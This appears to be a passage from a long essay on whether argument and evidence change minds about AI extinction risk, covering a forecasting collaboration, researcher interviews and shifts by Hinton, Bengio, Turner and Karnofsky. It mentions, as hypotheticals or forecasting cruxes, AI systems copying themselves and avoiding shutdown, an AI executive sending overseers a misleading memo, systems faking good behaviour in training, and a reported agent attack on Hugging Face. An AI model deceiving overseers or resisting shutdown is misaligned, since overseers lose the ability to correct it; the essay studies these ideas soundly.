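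This is decent evidence against the idea that the sceptics had never understood the argument. It would be stronger if someone other than the organisers had judged the summaries. For example, FRI could have mixed genuine sceptical statements with ones written by concerned participants and asked independent sceptics to tell them apart. FRI also didn't ask participants directly whether the other side had understood them, and some said without being asked that it hadn't. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned participants, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied.

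### Value of information

Even if the two sides understood each other, they might still disagree because they expected different events in the next few years. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. Participants estimated how probable each event was, and how probable an AI catastrophe would be if the event happened. From these answers, FRI worked out how probable each person would consider a catastrophe if the event didn't happen.

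Some events would change a person's mind a great deal but almost certainly won't occur. A useful crux needs both a fair chance of occurring and a large effect. *Value of information* (VOI) combines the two, by measuring how much a person can expect the answer to a question to change her estimate. Write *C* for the crux and *U* for an AI catastrophe by 2100. If a person's probability of *U* moves from *p* to *q*, the size of the update is

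D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

and the value of information is the average size over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U given not C), P(U))

With logarithms to base 10, these formulas reproduce the figures in an example from Rosenberg and colleagues. Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate of a catastrophe to 28%, and otherwise she will lower it to 15.7%. The sizes of these updates are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the VOI is 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

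That number is hard to interpret without the highest possible value for comparison. Alice would get that value by asking whether the catastrophe itself will happen, since the answer would take her to 0% or 100%. For someone at 20%, the VOI of that question is 0.217. The VOI of her crux is therefore about 2% of the maximum, even though either answer to it would move her by several points.

By this standard, the cruxes in the study were weak for most people. When FRI picked the best question for each person, it was worth 5.3% of the maximum for the median concerned participant and 9.5% for the median sceptic. A question would reach roughly the sceptics' figure if it had a 20% chance of raising someone's estimate from 1% to 3.4% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.4%.

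Some popular topics had no informational value for the median person in either group. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030, whether AI alone would write successful apps and academic review articles, and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before release. Participants often thought such events were unsurprising or had no clear connection to extinction.

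The most informative question for each group before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would react most if the median superforecaster from the tournament reached 5%. Concerned participants would react most if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Soares, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah, halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely explanation is that participants expect their peers to change their minds only for a good reason, so a change would be a sign of important news. It could also be that people follow their friends.

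### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

A question can be informative to two people without bringing them together. The study's second measure, *value of discrimination* (VOD), is the amount by which two people can expect their disagreement to shrink once they learn the answer. If their probabilities of catastrophe are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

G(a, b) = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

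and the value of discrimination is

VOD = G now − [P(C) × G if C happens + P(not C) × G if it doesn't]

A positive result means that they expect to disagree less and a negative one that they expect to disagree more.

The best crux on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI systems can plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would converge more after learning the answer to this question than after learning the answer to any other.

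FRI illustrates the calculation with the pair in the middle of the range, whom it calls Blake (sceptical) and Yael (concerned). Blake gives the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%. FRI combines the two by multiplying their odds and taking the square root, which comes to a probability of 22.2%.

| | Now | If testers find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
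| Yael's estimate of catastrophe | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |
| Disagreement (G) | 0.493 | 0.696 | 0.401 |

The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401 = 0.466, about 5% lower than the current 0.493 and consistent with the 5.35% that Rosenberg and colleagues report. They convert this into a fall of 1.2 points, but weighting the two gaps in the table directly gives a fall of about 1.0.

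Blake's view would hardly change whether or not testers find the dangerous abilities. If they do, the gap between the groups would widen. The gap is expected to narrow only because testers probably won't find them, which would make Yael less worried.

Yael doesn't expect even this much convergence. At Yael's own figure of 31.5% for the finding, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as it is now. At Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points. This follows from the rule that a person's present estimate must equal the average of her possible later ones. Two people can therefore expect a crux to bring them closer together only if they disagree about how probable it is, because then the answer would surprise one of them more than the other.

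In another pair, Flint, a sceptic, gave the METR question a 1% chance, while Riley gave it 55%. Learning the answer would close 23% of their disagreement. An advocate who wants a productive argument with an opponent could therefore look for a near-term event that one of them thinks probable and the other very improbable, and whose outcome would change at least one person's view of the risk.

The question about the five alignment researchers increases disagreement for a related reason. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved theirs, and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. The sceptic Claire's estimate, one in a billion, would stay the same either way. Both think the researchers probably won't change their minds, so the most likely result is that Riley becomes more worried and the disagreement grows. In expectation, it would grow by about 10%. Seven of the nine sceptics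 who answered this question said the outcome would make no difference to them.

There are other reasons why no single question closed much of the gap. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect to change her mind by much, because if she thought she had more than a 10% chance of going above 1%, her present estimate would already have to be higher. Whatever happens before 2030, almost anything could happen in the 70 years after it. People may also read the same event differently. If the event is a system resisting shutdown, someone who considers AI dangerous will picture an alarming case, while someone who doesn't will picture a technicality. FRI also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, which might change their views much more than any single event would.

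The numbers are rough. FRI asked twice whether AI would cause two disasters within three years, the second much larger than the first, once for a ten-minute answer and once for an hour's work. If it did, the median concerned participant's forecast would go to 37% according to the quick answers and 17% according to the careful ones. The median sceptic's would go to 0.32% and 1.3%, respectively. Because the same event would raise the concerned group's median forecast in the quick answers and lower it in the careful ones, a figure like 5.35% is too precise to take literally.

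### Expectations beyond 2030

The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI will become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450, with three sceptics saying never.

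Sceptics gave several reasons for the delay. A few important tasks may still require people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Machines may learn to handle the physical world much more slowly than they learn to reason. Society may also choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that it will exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, while the median concerned participant gave 4%.

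At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. Besides extinction, these included AI halving the human population or lowering average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes a bad outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
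| Never in this period | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups disagree largely about when AI will do serious harm. (Each figure is the median of separate answers, so the columns don't have to add up to 100%.)

That is only part of the explanation, because the survey both allowed more time and counted milder disasters. If the gap is measured in odds, counting milder disasters narrowed it more than allowing more time did. The concerned group's odds were 208 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe by 2100, but only about 6.5 times for any of the bad outcomes by the same date. Extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to about 1.6. Many sceptics therefore expect that AI could do terrible damage but think that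 humanity would survive it.

The size of the disagreement also depended on how AI would cause extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI will deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The medians for extinction caused by people misusing AI were much closer, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The sceptics accepted that an AI system might develop a goal that led it to kill everyone, but they saw no good reason to think such goals more likely than the many harmless ones.

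Participants disagreed about both how likely very fast economic growth is and what it would mean for the risk of extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave 2%. Ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about extinction if this happened, because it would show how powerful AI had become. Eight would become less worried, because people would evidently have kept control of the systems that produced the growth. Four wouldn't change their estimates.

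### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The last explanation is that the groups start from different assumptions about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction improbable from the outset. The concerned participants started from the last time a more intelligent species arrived. As humans spread across the continents, large mammals died out on most of them. Someone who starts from that precedent expects trouble once AI becomes much more capable than people, unless there is a reason to think this case is different.

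They also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Concerned participants were willing to rely on multi-step theoretical arguments, while sceptics doubted that such arguments say much about the future. If experts found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most of them agreed should work, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, but the median sceptic's would not change. If METR found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%.

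This helps explain why many hours of discussion achieved so little. The concerned group offered mostly theory, which the sceptics discounted on principle. Advocates would do better to show such sceptics an experiment than to explain the theory again.

### Objections to the study

FRI chose the study's 22 participants because they disagreed strongly and communicated well, so the results can't show how forecasters or AI researchers in general would react. The same exchange might have moved people in the middle much further, as it did the newcomers at Harvard. Selecting people for extreme answers could also produce some convergence without any persuasion, because extreme answers are often partly due to chance, and the same person's next answer tends to be milder.

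The strict definition of catastrophe makes the groups look further apart than a looser one would. It excludes a world in which AI has permanently seized power but left billions of people alive. The groups still disagree under a looser definition. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%. That gap is larger in percentage points than the one for existential catastrophe, though smaller as a ratio of odds.

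Open Philanthropy's role is another concern. The foundation funded the study, its staff helped choose the concerned participants and the reading, and panels of its researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Half of each panel would come from staff who work on reducing long-run risks to humanity. If this arrangement had biased the exchange towards alarm, the sceptics would probably have moved further than they did. But it did make the exchange uneven, because the sceptics had extra reading and sessions with specialists, and spent more than twice as many hours on the study. The study is therefore a more thorough test of whether sceptics respond to the case for AI risk than of whether advocates respond to the case against it.

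The journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed article on the work in December 2025, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle refers to the limits of adversarial collaboration, while the earlier report's subtitle referred to its potential and pitfalls. Peer review gives readers some assurance about the methods, but the sample is still small and there is still no comparison group.

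### What the sceptics' lack of movement means

Able people with no obvious stake in the matter heard the case for AI risk for 80 hours and were not persuaded. This may be because the case is weak. Long arguments about the future have often been wrong, and superforecasters are good at telling when to ignore them. They also had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%, whereas someone who has built a career on AI safety would find it painful to conclude that the danger is negligible.

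On the opposite reading, the sceptics would stay unmoved even if the case were sound, because they discount theory until someone demonstrates the danger. That approach will make them right about most supposed catastrophes but wrong about any that arrives without much warning. Their forecasting skill may also not carry over to this question. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that most evidence about forecasting ability comes from questions that are settled within two years. In one large comparison involving superforecasters, the average question stayed open for 214 days.

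The two readings imply different likelihood ratios. Suppose sceptics like these would keep their view 90% of the time if the case for AI risk were unsound and 60% of the time if it were sound. An onlooker who gave the case a 10% chance of being sound should then lower that to about 7% on learning that the sceptics kept their view. If the sceptics' rule would have led them to keep their view 90% of the time either way, the onlooker should stay at 10%. The METR question suggests that the sceptics do respond to some evidence, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a correct theoretical argument.

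The concerned group heard able sceptics explain at length why extinction is improbable, and its median estimate was still 20%. If the case for AI risk is weaker because it didn't persuade the sceptics, then the case for reassurance is also weaker because it didn't persuade the concerned group. Neither result is strong evidence on its own, partly because the members of each group share assumptions and so aren't eleven independent judges.

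### Adversarial collaborations on other subjects

Perhaps months of argument rarely change anyone's mind, whatever the subject. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. They contacted 87 people from 18 projects and received replies from 29 people from 13 projects. Three of the 29 had been neutral arbiters, and most of the others had been adversaries.

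About 34% reported that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, and 24% reported no updating. The other 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Some of these respondents said that each side's theory held under different conditions, and one objected that scientists' beliefs are irrelevant to science. Some changes were substantial. One scholar, for example, discovered that a decision in his team's own analysis had partly caused the contradiction between the two sides' results.

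No scholar said that the results had favoured their opponent. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the other side had moved towards them, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. An arbiter who had overseen several projects said she had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but that the results had not called for it, since they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating.

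FRI's participants may only appear more flexible than these scholars. Excluding the typing error, 15 of the 22 changed their estimates, 11 of them towards the other side. But probability estimates can show changes too small for a scholar to mention in a survey, and several participants were reacting to the news. Unlike FRI's participants, the scholars could design an experiment together and look at the result, yet only about a third of them clearly reported that someone had changed their mind.

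The true share may be lower still. Isch and colleagues heard only from scholars whose projects were finished or nearly finished, and none who had given up on a project replied. They also relied on people's memories of their own beliefs instead of measuring those beliefs before and after. FRI recorded its participants' beliefs in advance, so its small study is better evidence of how far people moved, though not of why.

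## What has changed the minds of AI researchers

The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study said a demonstration of dangerous abilities would shift their views more than theory would. The people who build and study AI provide a way to check this, because many of them have heard the arguments for AI risk and all have watched the systems improve.

### Interviews with 97 researchers

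In February and March 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates found 92 among people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and the other five through informal recommendations. The invitation offered payment and did not mention AI safety, so people worried about AI risk had no special reason to accept. But usually fewer than 5% replied, and Gates thinks those who did were unusually sociable or had time to spare.

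Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do all the jobs people do today, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gates then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. Gates asked researchers to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or causing side effects, instructions that nobody knows how to turn into a precise mathematical goal. The second argument was that such a system will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. For example, if the AI chief executive needs human approval for its plans, it might learn to send its overseers a one-page memo that leaves out the awkward facts.

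| Claim | Researchers who responded | Agreed at some point |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will arrive eventually | 96 | 73 |
| AI will not do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous | 95 | 55 |
| AI will have a dangerous incentive to avoid shutdown | 91 | 55 |

Many researchers expressed conflicting views during the conversation. At some point, 58 of them called the first argument invalid, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never arrive, but nine of them also estimated when it would. In the four cases that Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, which suggests that discussing the question changed those researchers' answers.

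Those who rejected the arguments often said that companies would test their systems before releasing them, that ordinary research would solve the problem, or that people would monitor the systems. These replies resemble the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, which relies on people having several chances to stop a dangerous system.

Gates emailed 86 of the researchers in July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, and 82 answered. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it led them to do something new at work.

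Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so the first figure is not a rate of persuasion. Among the 47 who had accepted the first argument during the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the other 35. Some of the doubters may have been persuaded later, while others may have found the subject interesting or worked out a better objection. The results for new actions fit persuasion better, since 19% of those who had accepted the argument reported a new action, compared with about 9% of the rest, but those percentages represent nine people and three.

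Researchers' stated interest in working on AI alignment was a poor guide to what they later did. None of the 13 who said in the interview that they might be interested later reported a new action. The 12 who did report one had all said they weren't interested or given no answer.

Gates had no comparison group, and the interviewer was also the one who asked about the interview's effects, so some researchers may have overstated them out of politeness. Still, half an hour or more of private conversation seems to have influenced many people who had not sought it out. Some of those who didn't want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in existing systems.

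### Which texts researchers liked

For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns then had about 28 randomly selected conference authors go through eight written and recorded introductions to the subject and rate how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each. "More Is Different for AI", a series of posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, did best, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on existential risk from power-seeking AI did worst. Researchers generally preferred technical material written by other researchers. They complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

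Gates and Burns did not ask how much each text changed anyone's estimate of the risk. One reader of their results pointed out that the two least popular pieces, by Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, might also be the most direct about extinction. People may like a text because it makes no alarming claims, so the most popular introduction could be among the least persuasive.

The exact ranking is also uncertain. When participants rated how much they liked each piece, Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 out of 7 and a talk by Gates about the interviews scored 5.4, a gap that chance could easily produce. Participants also received the pieces in the same order and could see who had written them, which may have affected the scores.

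Another reader objected that the study seemed to assume the arguments were right and only needed to be presented better. This is a serious objection, because if researchers reject philosophical arguments after often being misled by them, a more technical version of the same case might overcome their reasonable caution and persuade them wrongly. Gates replied that researchers might disagree because they have different goals. Someone who cared mainly about his own career, for example, could rationally work on AI even if the risk were high. That could explain why a person ignores a danger, but not why he thinks the argument for it is invalid.

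### Agreement without action

Marius Hobbhahn had a similar experience as a student in Germany. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, ranging from short chats beside a poster to invited talks. Most people were more open to concerns about AI risk than he had expected. They took him less seriously when he began with extinction, and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to control a system or understand how it works.

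Even those who agreed that the problem was important rarely changed what they did. Some wanted to call their existing research safety work without changing it much. Hobbhahn finds this understandable, because doctoral students need publications and a new field might not provide them. After another year of conversations, more often with lawmakers and journalists, he guessed that fewer than one in ten people meaningfully changed their actions.

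He found postdocs and professors the most dismissive, though he had spoken to only a handful of professors. They might have had more status to lose, or have learned from earlier hype that AI usually disappoints. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, age made little difference, and researchers who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, which measures how much they have published and how often others cite their work. Neither result shows who was right, but together they make it hard to attribute concern to inexperience or scepticism to stubbornness.

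### Why a better AI system can make an old argument persuasive

Hobbhahn noticed that the conversations became easier over the years. He thinks this was mainly because AI had become capable enough for people to picture the problems, although he admits he had also become more senior and better at explaining them. The people who took him seriously tended to expect AI to transform society soon. In Gates's interviews, too, researchers who thought AGI would never arrive were less likely to accept the arguments about its dangers.

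Timing matters a lot because a researcher can estimate the chance of catastrophe from AI surpassing people within 30 years by multiplying the chance that this happens by the chance of a catastrophe if it does.

| | 20% chance of catastrophe if AI surpasses people | 40% chance of catastrophe if AI surpasses people |
|---|---|---|
| **5% chance that AI surpasses people** | 1% | 2% |
| **50% chance that AI surpasses people** | 10% | 20% |

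Suppose a researcher puts the risk from advanced AI at 1% because she thinks such AI is far off. If an advocate persuades her that it is twice as likely to be hard to control, her estimate rises to only 2%, and she has little reason to change her career. Once she expects such AI soon, the same argument adds ten percentage points. A striking new system can also raise her estimate from 1% to 10% by making her expect such AI sooner, even if she is no more convinced that it would be hard to control. If asked later what changed her mind, she would credit the system, but it would have had little effect if she had never heard the argument.

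### Whether knowledge leads to concern

Field studied the question by asking experts what they knew. The survey went to 1,090 people, and 111 of them (about 10%) responded. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated how familiar they were with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements that Field had developed from 42 of Gates's interviews. Before reading anything, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

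The participants who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. For example, 41% of those less familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people) thought that we could always just turn off an AI system that behaved badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well or fairly well.

Field describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but the numbers show a weaker one. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, with a correlation of −0.23. Familiarity therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The paper's summary also understates how informed the experts were. It reports that 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, whereas in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

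Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the research may explain some of the scepticism. If so, teaching sceptics about AI safety should make them more concerned. But concern could also be what leads people to learn about the research, because someone who already fears AI has more reason to read about it than someone who thinks the fear is silly. People who find the first arguments weak may also stop reading, which is the selection effect Philip Trammell described.

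The safety researchers make the result harder to interpret. Most of them came from the same Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work, and they had chosen a career that requires knowledge of these ideas and usually some worry about them. On a five-point scale, their average agreement that people overstate the risks was 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity, then with a typical spread of answers, their inclusion would produce a correlation of about −0.18 even if knowledge and concern were unrelated in the other nine-tenths of the sample.

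Gates's interviews give a rough idea of what happens when everyone hears the argument. About 54% of the researchers who had not previously heard of AI alignment accepted the first argument at some point, compared with about 62% of those who had. Having heard of the subject before made only a small difference, and newcomers didn't need years of reading to find the argument sound or unsound.

An experiment would separate the explanations better than another survey. Researchers could randomly assign machine-learning students to a term-long course on AI safety or an unrelated subject, and measure their concern before the course, after it and a year later. If knowledge produces concern, the students who took the safety course should become more worried than the others. A cheaper study could question the same people every year and see whether their familiarity or their concern rises first. Either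 study should also measure how well people know the sceptics' arguments. Field tested only ideas from the safety literature, so an expert who had read every published criticism of that literature could still have scored low.

Field ran a small experiment of this kind, randomly assigning participants to read one of three warnings or a neutral article. Afterwards there was a slight trend towards concern, but no clear effect. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need information. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so Field could have missed a modest change. Each text also took less than five minutes to read, which makes it a poor substitute for a course.

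### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, are the best-known researchers to have become more worried about AI risk. According to MIT Sloan, Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the human brain. He told an interviewer in May 2023 that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people, Fortune (2023) reported. He now thought they were close to doing so.

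Hinton attributes his change of mind to what the models could do and how they compared with the brain, rather than to a debate or a colleague. TIME describes his worry about what would happen once developers scaled AI systems to the size of a human brain, which might have taken less than five years at the 2023 rate of growth. He had changed his first number in the calculation above. Someone who already expected machines to overtake people could accept everything Hinton said about the models and still have no new reason to think machines would be hard to control.

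He also left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. That explains when the public heard about his concern, but his views may have started to change earlier.

Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, according to TIME, and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. He compared the experience to believing you have acted well all your life and then hearing that you have been building a bomb.

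In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio says he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. He gave little thought to the possible misuse of his own research because it seemed so far from human abilities. In an August 2023 essay, he called this "wrong and short-sighted". He also thinks he paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. ChatGPT seems to have made him take seriously a danger he already knew about.

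Bengio says he would really like someone to convince him that there is no need to worry. If that is true, he did not become alarmed because the conclusion suited him, which makes his change of mind somewhat better evidence. But someone who has publicly changed his mind, despite how hard that was for him personally, may find it difficult to change it back.

Such accounts are testimony, and publicity can distort them. In May 2023, the BBC reported in a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. Memory can also turn a gradual change into a sudden one, because a single moment makes a better story than years of growing doubt. Hinton and Bengio both spoke within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so they had less time to forget,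 but neither had kept a public record of monthly estimates that others could check.

LeCun saw the same systems as Hinton and Bengio and did not become alarmed. He understands the technology as well as they do, so competent observers can disagree about whether ChatGPT's abilities are cause for worry. Anyone who counts Hinton and Bengio as two votes for concern should count LeCun as one against it, and remember that Hinton and Bengio are long-standing colleagues who may have influenced each other.

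### People who moved the other way

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, came to reject arguments he had helped to develop. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), on which he was lead author, proved that in many simple environments, most goals are best served by keeping options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. In *Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong* (2024), he criticised several of the field's standard arguments. One is that far more possible goals would lead an AI system to fake good behaviour during training than to behave well sincerely, so a trained system will probably be faking. Turner replied that training doesn't pick a goal at random from the possible ones, so counting them gives almost no evidence about which goal a system will end up with.

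His reasons concerned the arguments, and no public event prompted them. An advocate can examine his objection without trusting his memory or motives, so it is more useful than a report that he feels calmer. But he rejected particular arguments, and someone could agree with him and still fear AI for other reasons.

Events and private conversations, like arguments, can make people less worried about AI risk as well as more worried. The public response to AI reduced the concern of one participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, and the writer Richard Hanania credits private conversations with reducing his.

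Famous examples can't establish how often AI researchers become more worried about the risks and how often they become less worried. A pioneer who fears his own invention makes international news, while a safety researcher who gradually stops worrying may just change projects. Some sceptics would add that the safety researcher has a financial reason to keep quiet if his job depends on AI being seen as dangerous. Advocates could reply that researchers at AI companies have a financial reason to keep quiet about their fears.

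### Events since ChatGPT

Surveys avoid the bias towards famous converts, but they are not much better at showing why researchers changed their minds. The median estimate in the AI Impacts survey doubled between 2023 and 2024, plausibly because of new AI systems and the news about them, but the shift could partly reflect differences in who answered each time.

Researchers may also have become more willing to admit concern about AI risk as it became less embarrassing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on alignment and existential risk as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, a professor of AI at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies how AI models work, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. According to Transformer, safety research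 has gained ground as the idea of transformative AI has become more mainstream. Some academics may have been persuaded by the evidence while others followed their colleagues, and both groups would give the same answer in a survey.

The doubters in Gates's interviews had asked for an example from a real system, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer to that. It didn't change the views of everyone who accepted the facts. Andrew McAfee criticised OpenAI over the attack but kept his estimate of the risk near zero, which is consistent if he gives the attack a likelihood ratio of about 1. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months after the attack, but the timing doesn't show that the attack changed his view.

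The surveys don't settle the question either. AI Impacts collected its answers in 2024, long before the attack, and Cybernews has no earlier round to compare with its October 2026 survey of 103 researchers. Gates's 97 interviewees would be a better group to ask, because there is a record of what each of them thought in early 2022, including which objections seemed decisive. Interviewers could ask for their current views and reasons before showing them the old transcripts, so that they couldn't adjust their memory of what they used to believe. If those who had wanted real examples are now more worried and the others are not, that would be good evidence that the examples changed their minds.

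## Whether exchanges with critics have exposed mistakes

Mill and Good both expected critics to catch errors that a person would miss on her own. The best evidence that critics do this is cases where someone admitted a specific error, or where two sides made predictions and events showed which side was right. The AI-risk debate has produced a few such cases, though most of the errors were not about the probability of catastrophe.

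### Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky wrote the essays that sceptics read at the start of the 2023 collaboration, but was once a prominent critic of the people warning about AI. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007 and soon heard about the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He always took the subject seriously. In a blog post for GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, and that he was open to changing his mind in either direction.

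In 2012, Karnofsky published his objections on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with the institute's supporters. The institute wanted to learn how to give an extremely powerful AI system "Friendly" goals, meaning goals compatible with what people want. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute believed it had succeeded and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked its argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched the system on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

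He also accused the institute of neglecting the difference between a *tool* and an *agent*. Both calculate which action would score best by some measure. A tool shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky considered tools much safer and thought they should be "our default picture" of how advanced AI would work. His third complaint was that the institute had several features he associated with ineffective organisations.

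The institute conceded the third complaint immediately. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, had replied to a draft that Karnofsky's criticisms were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not clearly answered in the institute's writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Muehlhauser listed improvements such as consolidating the bank accounts and having several people check them. He recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers on becoming director, most said nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Another commenter, evidently Eliezer Yudkowsky, admitted that he had known he lacked the ability to run the organisation.

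Muehlhauser also pointed out that many of the improvements had started before Karnofsky wrote. The critique therefore led the institute to admit the problem publicly, but Karnofsky was not the first to notice it.

Neither side conceded on tools and agents. The same commenter replied that the mathematics of a safe tool would not be much easier to get right than that of a safe agent. A systems administrator objected from everyday experience that he often wrote programs to answer a question and, once they did so reliably, let them act with as little human input as possible.

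People were still arguing about this eleven years later. In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (2023), JP Addison judged that both sides had been "fairly wrong", because AI had become more general than Karnofsky's side expected but was still very poor at acting independently. Another respondent thought AI was clearly heading towards agents, and said he would consider himself very wrong if the best systems of 2028 still couldn't carry out long series of actions without people. Companies now give AI agents long tasks with little supervision, so this respondent looks right and Karnofsky's default picture looks wrong. This happened because people find it convenient to let a reliable tool act, as the systems administrator had guessed.

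Karnofsky's first objection has held up better. By his account, the institute's staff once thought they might build general AI well before anyone else. They did not, and MIRI's Nate Soares now wants a treaty to monitor large training runs. A later post, *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, suggests that slowing AI down may have been the right aim from the start.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

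In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) announced that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of supporting work on AI risk. He was at Open Philanthropy by then, so the change affected where a large foundation spent its money. His longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, traces the change to a mistake about experts.

He had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that AI researchers ignored the institute because they had strong objections they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess was that the tool–agent distinction was one of these objections. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI, he came to think that their colleagues were mostly uninterested, or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

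The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) was a better test. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to the institute's and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, the AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that aligning AI with human values was a problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing and saw no AI researcher use the tool–agent argument. Reports from an AI safety conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden objections did not exist.

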